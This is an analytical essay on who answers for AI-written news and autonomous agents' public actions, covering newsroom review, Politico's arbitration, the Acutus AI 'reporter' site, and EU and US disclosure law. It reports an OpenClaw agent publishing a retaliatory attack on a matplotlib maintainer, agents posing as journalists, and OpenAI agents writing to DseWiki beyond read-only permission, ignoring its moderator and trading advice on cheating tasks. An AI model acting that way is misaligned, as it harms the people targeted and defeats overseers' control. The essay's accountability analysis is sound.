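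Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television pointed out that it is also easy for editors to check AI output without opening the passages it cites. For much the same reason, she doubts that the EU AI Act's exemption for text that a person has reviewed will work well in practice. Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of Nigeria's Media Trust Group, complained that many young people in his newsroom want to use the tool to finish quickly and are not thinking much. If he is right, some future checkers will never acquire the skills that Bainbridge said people lose through disuse.

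These are managers' impressions, and nobody measured how many errors a tired editor misses. But the strain could plausibly continue because of how newsrooms judge AI. In a survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, efficiency was the most common measure of AI's success, with 42 per cent reporting time saved. If software saves an hour of writing but a proper check takes 50 minutes, a newsroom that judges AI by time saved has an obvious reason to shorten the check.

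Even an alert editor with plenty of time would miss some faults. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gave the example of translation software that uses male pronouns too often, a fault that is visible across 10,000 texts but not in any single one. Kasper Lindskow of the Danish publisher JP/Politikens likewise wants people to look for patterns across the whole output as well as check individual articles. Looking for patterns is a different job from approving articles before publication, and it needs somebody with the authority to change the system.

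### Choices that the approving editor cannot see

In their November study, *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) looked at the decisions that come before and after an editor's approval. They interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia, most of them in editorial, production or technical jobs.

Many of these people customize general-purpose chatbots with their own prompts and source material and use them to research stories. The choice of chatbot and prompt can affect what goes into an article. One journalist asked an AI tool about a subject she had covered before and got back only her own earlier articles. Another found that differently framed questions produced opposite answers, each supported by sources from the same outlet.

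Yu and colleagues tested whether such tools could miss relevant reporting. In one case they asked three AI systems an open question that a publicly available German investigation answered. Two failed to find the relevant figures and the third gave wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the investigation's web address, all three answered correctly. An editor who checked every sentence in an article based on the first answers might have caught the wrong figures but would have had no reason to suspect that the investigation existed. The test doesn't show how often this happens or whether an ordinary web search would have done better.

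The text can also change after approval. Some newsrooms use AI to rewrite one article for different groups of readers, and an interviewee pointed out that nobody can read a thousand versions. Yu and colleagues listed the two to four points a reader needed to understand each of 12 articles, then had language models adapt the articles for five audiences. None of the adaptations changed an article's main idea, but on average they kept only about three-quarters of the essential points. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that share by about five percentage points.

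The versions for different readers also left out different points. When Google's Gemini rewrote articles for specialists and for readers with intermediate language skills, about a third of the essential points it kept appeared in only one of the two versions. The version for specialists might say that the council plans to close the depot, will vote next month and has costed only one option, while the simpler version leaves out the costing. Both versions would be accurate, and both would come from an article the editor had approved. The researchers used their own judgement to list the essential points, and each article had so few that losing one changes the percentages a lot.

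Yu and colleagues also asked who should answer for errors. Six of the 16 interviewees named a human author or editor, though mostly in reply to hypothetical cases. One described a colleague who had to leave her job over an AI-generated image in a news report. The interviewee felt sorry for her because she had been busy and stressed, but thought this was what it meant for journalists to own their stories. A junior journalist at a state-affiliated organisation in China was less sure, saying, "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far."

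A manager at a German public broadcaster said management is responsible for errors in AI text, because no organisation can employ 15,000 people to double-check it. She made an exception for employees who use AI negligently or skip the approval procedure. She also said she uses her own AI assistant at work, because her employer restricts which tools staff may use and the official one doesn't cover everything she needs. Her exception could therefore make her responsible for an error in that work.

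Responsibility returns to individuals when an organisation's official procedure does not quite fit the work and staff go around it to get the work done. When something goes wrong, the organisation can show that they broke the rules. Yu and colleagues compare this to Elish's moral crumple zone. The comparison is fair only if the employee could not have done the job properly by following the procedure, and we cannot tell from sixteen interviews how often that is so. The interviews do suggest that a complainant should ask about the tools the newsroom supplied and the deadline it set, as well as the name on the article.

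### The arbitration over Politico's AI tools

At Politico, the American political news organisation, nobody edited the AI text. The journalists could challenge this because their union, the PEN Guild, had negotiated contract rules on AI. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

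The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries covered the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024 and appeared near the top of the homepage. Capitol AI Report-Builder generated 500-word reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations of articles by Politico's journalists.

On 26 November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract with both the summaries and the reports. The company had not given proper notice or bargained. It had published the summaries outside its normal content system, without human editing, and did not correct their factual errors or add missing context. The reports contained glaring errors, and no editor had reviewed them. According to Talking Biz News, the union complained that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars. The union also alleged that the company quietly removed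 errors without following its usual correction procedure.

The arbitrator wrote that AI would clearly win if speed were the goal and accuracy and accountability could be sacrificed. But he thought that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match people if both were minimum requirements. Those instances were two unedited products from 2024, so his reasoning doesn't rule out AI drafts that an editor has properly checked.

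Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would keep their commitments under the contract (Ponsford, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, 2025). They also said that Politico must adapt quickly and did not intend to be left behind. After several more months of negotiation over the remedy, Politico agreed in May 2026 to shut down the Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, 2026).

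This case meets all of Bovens's conditions. Management had to justify its conduct to an arbitrator who could question management and pass judgement, and it lost two products as a result. Most of the detail comes from the winning side, but management did not dispute the findings in its statement to staff.

The grievance process was slow, however, with the remedy coming 21 months after the union filed its first grievances in August 2024. It was also open only to the union. If a summary attributed somebody else's decision to a politician, the politician could not have complained under the journalists' contract, and neither could a subscriber who relied on a faulty report. They benefited because the journalists' interest in their own reputation happened to coincide with readers' interest in accurate news. The clause, as the union summarises it, also requires human oversight without specifying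 how much, so Politico might have had a better defence if an editor had briefly looked at each summary and approved it.

### Forty-four seconds at The Wire by Acutus

The Wire by Acutus is an anonymous American news site that opened on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, on subjects such as AI policy, Senate races and pharmacy reform. It describes its work as independent reporting but names no editors or reporters. Johnston (2026) investigated the site in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* after it asked to interview Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group.

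The email to Calvin, from a "Michael Chen", asked for comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. It gave the article's full title in advance and offered only written questions. Johnston could find no reporter of that name connected with the site. The site's code refers to a "reporter agent" that uploads interviews and an "AI interviewer" for which a person can suggest questions, so Chen was almost certainly an AI agent. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, did give the site his views, and wrote on LinkedIn that independent journalists produced it.

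Johnston ran all the articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 69 per cent as fully AI-generated, 28 per cent as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three articles as written by people. Such detectors can be wrong, but the code supports the result. It contains an editing screen with a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for background information for the AI to use.

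The site also exposed the editing history of every article to anyone who opened the right address in a browser. Software had reviewed each draft for style, accurate quotations, sources and facts, listing problems and proposing corrections. The history includes the time each problem was marked as resolved. The median time between the first and last resolution was 44 seconds, and the median time from the last resolution to publication was 10 seconds. The software's overall verdict was that 42 of the 94 articles needed revision, and the site published all 42.

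At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 180 words in 44 seconds. That isn't enough time to read a full-length article, let alone compare its quotations with their sources. But the measured time starts only when somebody resolves the first problem, so an editor could have studied the draft for an hour beforehand. The verdict "needs revision" may also have come before the corrections and never been updated. Neither explanation seems likely for a site run like this one, but the timestamps don't exclude them.

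They don't prove that a person was involved either. Johnston presumes that somebody resolved the problems and published the articles. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* calls the process fully automated, but the evidence doesn't establish that. If a person did approve the 42 articles, they did so with a warning in front of them, and are more to blame than someone who left a machine running.

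The people she wrote about also cannot reach her. One article attacked John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, for saying on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. It listed the clients of his separate consulting business and reported that the site had asked each of them whether they planned to keep working with him. Sherman could lose customers over this, and the site does not name the person who decided to contact them. He would have the same problem even if the approval had been slow and careful.

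### The evidence about who paid for the site

Johnston is the executive director of The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies and is critical of OpenAI. He says the political network he was investigating had also targeted him through an anonymous account. His stake in the story has little bearing on the timestamps and the code, which any visitor to the site could inspect, but it is a reason for caution about his claims on the funding, where he had to infer a good deal.

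Johnston suspects that Leading the Future paid for at least some of the site's work. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and it mostly supports candidates who oppose strict regulation of AI. His argument depends on a chain of connections.

| Connection | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From Acutus to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm | Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and the firm's president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or shared two of them. One article quotes him, and others favour causes of the firm's clients |
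| From Novus to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm | Novus lists it as a client |
| From Targeted Victory to Leading the Future | The consulting firm's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC |
| From Leading the Future to OpenAI | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife donated $25 million to the super PAC |

These connections don't prove that Acutus was funded through them. Only about 15 per cent of the articles concerned AI, and many of the others suited drug makers, cryptocurrency companies or Republican Senate candidates. That looks more like the work of a public relations firm with several clients than a project of one super PAC. Johnston himself wrote that the super PAC "may be" using the site. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial.

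The super PAC Leading the Future replied, in a statement quoted in Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, that it had not known of Acutus and did not use it, but that an outside vendor apparently had, without its knowledge. It said it had ended its work with that vendor. A contractor of the super PAC therefore probably did use Acutus, though the statement does not identify the contractor or the articles.

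In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* stated that the Brockmans had supported the super PAC Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that the company neither directed its activities nor had any insight into them. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes this, quoting text messages in which Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's sister organisation, named OpenAI as one of his four funders and said that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money. The messages concern the network in general and do not mention Acutus, so they are not evidence that OpenAI knew about the site.

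In August, Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* found that the site was still online but had published nothing new since Johnston's investigation. It had attracted almost no readers even before that. The article also states as fact that large companies and super PACs had backed the site, but nobody has established this. Publicity apparently stopped the publishing, but the operator had exposed the evidence by accident. If the operator had been more careful, Johnston would have had only a strange email and an AI detector's result.

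### Time, competence, information and the power to refuse

An editor's approval is meaningful if she had the time to check the article, the competence to recognise an error, the information to find it and the power to refuse publication. An outsider can ask for evidence of each.

Review time is the easiest thing to measure. A newsroom can record how long each draft was open before somebody approved it, and publish the median. Editors can inflate the figure by leaving drafts open without reading them, but a very low median is hard to justify. Scroll's limit on how much staff must review is better, because it prevents the need to rush.

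Airports test luggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images, and newsrooms could test editors' competence in a similar way. An editor would occasionally receive a draft with a planted error, and the system would hold the draft back if she approved it. This would show how many errors she catches and give her something to find, which should help with the boredom Bainbridge described. It would also show whether she approves nearly everything because the drafts are good or because she has stopped reading them. She would still need to report some stories herself to stay in practice.

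Along with the finished text, the editor should be able to see which sources the agents consulted and rejected, and the passage that supports each claim. Yu and colleagues also want newsrooms to review the prompts and assistants that journalists use repeatedly, so that a colleague can notice when a tool always draws on the same few outlets. Few editors have time to go through all this for every article, but they need it when something looks odd or a reader complains.

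Journalists' power to refuse depends on their employer. Columbia Journalism Review reports that McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, intends to put reporters' bylines on AI-generated content unless a union contract prohibits it. A reporter without such a contract may then have to answer for text even though she could not refuse the byline. An editor with a reject button may not be free to use it, for instance if she must write a replacement before the deadline or if her manager counts rejected drafts against her. Whoever sets those conditions should answer for the articles the editor approves under them.

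## AI agents that published without a person's approval

In two cases from 2026, AI agents published text on public websites, apparently without anyone's approval, and the people affected had nobody to complain to, not even an editor who had approved the text too quickly. In February, a hobbyist's agent published an attack on a software developer. From May to July, agents belonging to OpenAI posted thousands of messages on a German site for programmers.

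### MJ Rathbun's article about Scott Shambaugh

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, reviews changes that other people propose on GitHub. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small change meant to make the library faster. The account belonged to an AI agent built with OpenClaw, software released about two weeks earlier that lets a language model act on the internet by itself.

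In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts, Shambaugh explains that he declined the code because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners. Describing the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code whoever wrote it.

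The agent went through Shambaugh's earlier contributions and wrote a 1,100-word article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. It published the article on its blog and posted a link under the declined request, telling him that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib. The article stayed online, although Willison (2026) noted the next day that the agent had also posted an apology. Willison added that the agent was still busy in other open-source projects.

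Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's article. This is only his impression, but some readers clearly believed the agent. He was unusually well prepared to respond, since he knew how such agents worked and had time to write a reply the same day.

### How far a person directed the attack

The operator kept the agent running for six days after the article appeared, then contacted Shambaugh anonymously. In Shambaugh's fourth post, which the AI Incident Database has reprinted, the operator calls the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, manage its own schedule and blog often, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually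 told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent passed on complaints about the article, the operator told it to act more professionally.

The timing of the agent's public actions on GitHub fits this account. Shambaugh's third post, on The Shamblog, describes activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared eight hours into that period. A person wouldn't keep that schedule, so the record is good evidence that software was doing the work. It doesn't show what the operator typed during those hours, and one short message would have been enough to order an attack.

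The operator also published the agent's instruction file, which OpenClaw calls its soul document. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not back down when it was right, and champion free speech. It also contained instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information, but none to retaliate against anyone. Shambaugh found the file remarkable mainly because it was so ordinary and used none of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards.

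The file doesn't show who wrote it. OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own instructions, and its standard file includes an invitation to do so. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while other lines read like AI text. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about free speech and not backing down had appeared. The agent had posted a matching version without the last few lines, but the operator could upload to the same blog, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

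Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person pretended to be an agent. These personal estimates seem reasonable. Willison also thought that an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but pointed out that a person could easily have prompted it.

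Shambaugh thinks it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack, because harassment that is easy to produce and untraceable is dangerous either way. He is right about the danger to victims, but the distinction greatly affects what the operator is to blame for. Someone who orders an attack is to blame for its contents, while someone who tells an agent not to ask questions is to blame for neglect. Even on the operator's own account, a responsibility gap could have lasted only until the first complaint, after which the operator knew what the agent had done and left it running.

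In a GitHub comment, the agent argued that a boss who corrects an employee only afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urges restraint beforehand. But a boss who could have set limits in advance and didn't bears more responsibility. An operator can also switch an agent off.

### Why nobody could make the operator answer

Shambaugh and thousands of onlookers were asking questions, so there was a forum in Bovens's terms, but nobody knew who the actor was. GitHub hosted the agent's account and its blog but had no duty to find out who ran the agent or to tell Shambaugh. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. This is sensible because it keeps private data away from the agent, but it also removed the obvious links to a person.

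The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. One of them may well have had the operator's payment details, but an outsider wouldn't have known which one to ask. Shambaugh could have considered suing an unnamed defendant for defamation and asking the court to order GitHub to hand over its records. That would have taken money and time, and people were already reading the article.

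Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. Instead, he appealed publicly for the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. Somebody responded with an explanation that nobody could verify, but never said why the agent had kept running for six days, and faced no consequences. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

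### Ars Technica's invented quotations

On 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the affair, with quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. He asked for a correction.

TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* summarises a statement by the reporter, Benj Edwards, who said he was ill with Covid and working from bed when he used an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post. The tool refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, and put it in the article as a quotation without checking it against the original. He said his co-author had played no part in the error.

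Ars retracted the article the same day, according to MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry*. Two days later its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised in a note, where he said that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and that the site had found no other cases in its recent work. Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month, as Harrison Dupré first reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Ars promised readers a guide to how it does and doesn't use AI.

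Shambaugh, though he had just been misquoted, held this up as an example of accountability working. The article carried two names, an editor explained the failure, readers responded in more than 1,300 comments, and there were consequences. It is less clear whether the right people faced them. Edwards could have compared the quotations with the post in a few minutes, so he isn't a crumple zone in Elish's sense. But whoever edited the article evidently didn't compare them either, and the newsroom should also explain why a feverish reporter was finishing a story from bed.

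### OpenAI's agents on DseWiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. In *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (4 September 2026), Seetharaman and Satter reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site. The agents used its pages to exchange messages, including advice on cheating at their tasks. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had discovered the edits in late August.

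Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) ("European Union examines a serious security incident caused by autonomous agents") reports that the activity lasted from 11 May to 2 July and gives a slightly lower count of 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that the agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it. The wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, but the agents kept posting.

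The site was largely dormant, so the messages can't have misled many people. The Wikimedia Foundation found that OpenAI's agents had also edited Wikipedia and other wikis, according to Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI’s AI agents across its platforms*. Those edits were in test areas that the general public doesn't see, except for a few changes to the settings of a citation tool. OpenAI said it was analysing the activity with the foundation.

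About half the agents on DseWiki had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Anyone can choose such a name, so the researchers also relied on server logs and repeated visits by OpenAI employees. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to the company. If those visitors were OpenAI staff, somebody there knew about the agents by early July, two months before the public did.

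OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report. People familiar with the matter had told Reuters that company officials had known for weeks, and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI later said it hadn't disclosed the edits because they weren't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

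This reasoning would be easier to accept if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems. They altered someone else's website, and its moderator had to clean up after them. OpenAI may have seen the edits as another example of a known problem, but the moderator needed to know whose agents they were and how to stop them.

Responsibility is otherwise simpler here than with MJ Rathbun. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and could switch them off, so responsibility for the edits didn't have to be traced through a chain of suppliers. Shambaugh knew what had happened to him but not whom to ask about it. OpenAI was the obvious company to ask about the wiki, but the public didn't know until September that it had anything to explain.

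### Who has to be told

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. Nolan says Article 55 of the Act sets a deadline of 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* instead attributes deadlines to a code of practice that OpenAI has signed, an account that fits the Act's looser wording.

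| Source of the duty | Who receives the report | Time limit | Does it cover the wiki? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | If the edits count as a serious incident |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office and national authorities | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Not clearly |
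| US law | Nobody | None | No |
| OpenAI's own framework, since 16 September | The public | Six or 12 business days, none for complex cases | If OpenAI decides that it does |

A Commission spokesman confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether it was prompt. OpenAI had said that neither it nor the rest of the field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed a code that sets one, but concedes that a dormant wiki full of messages doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. The reports go to authorities, so even a prompt one might not have reached the wiki's moderator.

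No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, though OpenAI (2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the legal requirements it has to meet. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also mentions investigations of "critical safety incidents". But Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, who investigated Acutus, told *Fortune* that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like these. After an earlier incident, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

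A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Going by that description, the bill may not help much with the wiki, because a developer could report what a model is capable of without reporting what it has done to somebody's website.

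Under OpenAI's own framework, published in September, any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that cases that may require notifying outsiders go on a slow track with no deadline. Another case like DseWiki could well end up there. Still, OpenAI voluntarily released six reports with the framework, including some on models that had hidden mistakes from users.

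The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that labs cannot be left to decide whether to disclose what he calls rogue AI activity, and wants a legal duty to disclose it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the evaluation organisation METR, relies mostly on public reports, so it cannot rule out much worse cases that companies kept quiet or never noticed. Voluntary disclosure can't settle that doubt, because only the company knows what it left out. A legal duty would help with incidents that companies keep quiet, but not with those they fail to notice.

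### Registering agents, suing operators and giving hosts duties

Shambaugh calls for making AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, holding operators liable, and requiring platforms to enforce these rules. He doesn't work out the details, and each proposal works better in one of the two cases than in the other.

An agent register would link every agent's account to a person or company. Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an agent, so he would have learned nothing from an "AI" label, but a link to the operator would have given him somebody to contact on the first day. The register would have helped DseWiki less, because OpenAI had no reason to register agents as contributors to a site where it hadn't allowed them to write. To cover such cases, agents would have to identify themselves on every visit, even when they only read. The moderator could then have written to OpenAI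 in June, if the agents, which were already ignoring one restriction, had obeyed this one.

Privacy is the most serious objection to a register. A host can't reliably tell which accounts belong to agents, so it might have to ask everyone for proof of identity to enforce registration. Many people write code and edit wikis under pseudonyms, some because they fear an employer or a government. The register could keep names sealed until a court asks for them, but someone would still have to guard the list.

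Anyone who can modify an open-source agent can remove whatever identifies it. Shambaugh says that the big labs' safeguards won't help with open models running on people's own computers. A register would therefore fail to identify a determined harasser. It might still help identify careless operators, and the most likely account is that MJ Rathbun's operator was careless.

Operators can be held liable without a register, but a plaintiff has to be able to identify the operator to sue. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026. It would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would also be liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

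MJ Rathbun hacked nothing, so the bill wouldn't apply to its operator. In the DseWiki case, one expert called the agents' tampering with the site a hacking attempt and OpenAI disagreed, so a court would have to decide whether it was one, then put a value on the damage to a site that hardly anyone used. The bill's rule for developers also worries people who give software away. A company can withdraw a dangerous product, but a volunteer can't withdraw code that thousands of strangers have copied, and it is unclear what precautions a court would expect of her. If courts expected too much, volunteers much like Shambaugh would be among those who stopped publishing code.

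At the Senate hearing where Hawley made his case, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting of incidents instead, and several senators agreed with him. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. The two ideas depend on each other to some extent, because a site's owner can't sue over an incident that the operator hasn't disclosed.

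Duties on hosts have to take account of the differences between them. DseWiki's moderator was already deleting pages by hand, so a duty to check every contributor's identity might have forced the site to close. GitHub could do far more, but Shambaugh didn't want it to delete MJ Rathbun's account, because that would have destroyed the public record of what the agent had done. A duty to preserve its records and forward his complaint to whoever had opened the account would have helped him more, and GitHub could have done both without revealing anyone's name.

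## Who the law holds responsible for automated editorial decisions

Existing law holds someone responsible for many automated editorial decisions, although registers of AI agents and duties for hosts such as GitHub are still mostly proposals. The European Union, the United States and China differ greatly in whom they hold responsible and who may question that party.

| | Who must answer | For what | To whom |
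|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The platform, or the publisher of AI-written text | Reasons, complaints, risks and labels | Affected users and regulators |
| United States | Whoever wrote the content; the platform only sometimes | Harm that a court recognises | Whoever can sue |
| China | The platform, and the chief editor of a news service | What the feed promotes and what it lets through | State regulators |

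### What platforms owe their users in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, covers companies that host what other people post. It mostly lets them choose their own rules for removing and ranking lawful posts, but regulates how they explain and review their decisions. These duties fall on the company, whether an employee, a contractor or a language model made the decision.

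Under Article 17, if Facebook removes the passenger's posts about the bus depot protest, it must tell her what facts it relied on, which law or rule she broke, whether software found the posts or decided to remove them, and how she can contest the removal. The reasons must be specific enough for her to challenge the decision, so a notice that says only "spam" would probably fall short.

The article also covers demotion. If X's spam detector stops recommending someone's post in the EU, X must normally give her reasons for that post, and the monthly totals in its pilot wouldn't be enough. But this duty applies only when a company restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the company's terms, so X doesn't have to give reasons when a post ranks low because Phoenix predicted few replies. An author can lose as many readers either way, and she can't tell from the outside whether she is entitled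 to reasons.

Under Article 20, users, including people who reported a post that the platform left up, have at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and not solely by automated means, but the article doesn't require anyone to read the post. A supervisor who confirms the software's recommendation two hundred times a shift might well satisfy it. If the complaint fails, an independent dispute body can review the case, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

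Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms, in plain language, the main criteria their recommender systems use, why some count for more than others, and how users can change them. This explains the policy rather than individual decisions. X could comply by listing the actions it predicts and roughly how much each one matters, and a reader still couldn't work out why the footballer's arrest came above the depot. The Commission has begun to enforce such duties. In February 2026 it opened proceedings against the clothing retailer Shein. According to Pingen (2025), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the proceedings also examine whether Shein discloses its main ranking criteria and offers an option that doesn't rely on profiling.

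Articles 34 and 35 apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess the risks their services create, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate, elections and public health, and how their ranking and moderation systems contribute. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the ranking. In its first annual report, in November 2025, the EU's board of national regulators stressed that these risks come from a platform's design and large-scale effects rather than from single posts. These articles therefore come closest to addressing who set the threshold and what they knew about its errors.

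The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit and appoint a head of compliance who reports directly to the board. The role resembles the overseer Thompson wanted, although the platform pays the salary. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But the company writes the first assessment itself and can leave out what it prefers not to discuss, as X did with Grok. The Commission's proceedings over X's recommender system show how long a regulator can take to address a platform's ranking of content.

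### Which AI-written articles need a label

RuntimeWire and Redazione Zero publish their own articles, so the DSA's rules about users' posts don't help their readers much. Article 50(4) of the AI Act is more relevant. An operator that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

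This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed several other deadlines in the Act but did not change this one, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. A separate duty to put machine-readable marks in AI output was delayed until 2 December, but only for systems already on the market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people who know the subject, with fact-checking as the minimum. A grammar check, a review by another AI system, a cursory approval or simply having an editorial policy isn't enough. The exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off. The person with editorial responsibility must hold ultimate legal responsibility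 for the publication, and readers should be able to find that person's contact details easily.

These criteria give fairly clear results for most of the outlets discussed earlier. The American outlets have to comply if they foresee readers in the EU.

| Publisher | What a person does before publication | Exempt from the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Mediahuis's trial | Reviews every article | Yes, if the review includes the facts |
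| A newsroom whose AI adapts approved articles for different readers | Approves only the original | Not for versions with substantive changes |
| RuntimeWire | Approves about six articles in ten; the rest follow rules written in advance | Not for the rest |
| Redazione Zero | Nothing; the publisher answers complaints afterwards | No |
| The Wire by Acutus | Perhaps resolves flagged problems, in a median of 44 seconds | No, and it names nobody responsible |
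| Grokipedia | Nothing; Grok checks the articles | No |

The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also give established publishers some leeway, since media companies may use their existing editorial procedures to show that they qualify. To check whether an editor had read a particular article, an inspector would need a record that few newsrooms keep. Still, the Commission has said in writing that a click does not count as a review.

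The company that decides to use the system is responsible for the label. Journalists who work under its instructions are not, which in this case should protect them from taking the blame for a system they have little control over. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies it is whichever is lower, so a one-person site with a turnover of 200,000 euros could be fined at most 6,000 euros.

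The advice to publish contact details applies only to text that somebody has reviewed, because it is part of the exemption. For an unreviewed article, Article 50(4) requires a label but no name. A label alone wouldn't help a hotel owner who wanted an article corrected, although older EU rules on electronic commerce do require commercial sites to identify themselves.

The article also doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot gives only to the person who asked for it. For the same reason, it probably doesn't cover a notification summary on one person's phone. It is less clear whether the article covers an AI Overview that thousands of people see after typing the same words. It doesn't cover hobbyists who use AI for purely personal purposes, so MJ Rathbun's operator might not have had to label anything.

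### Section 230 and the First Amendment

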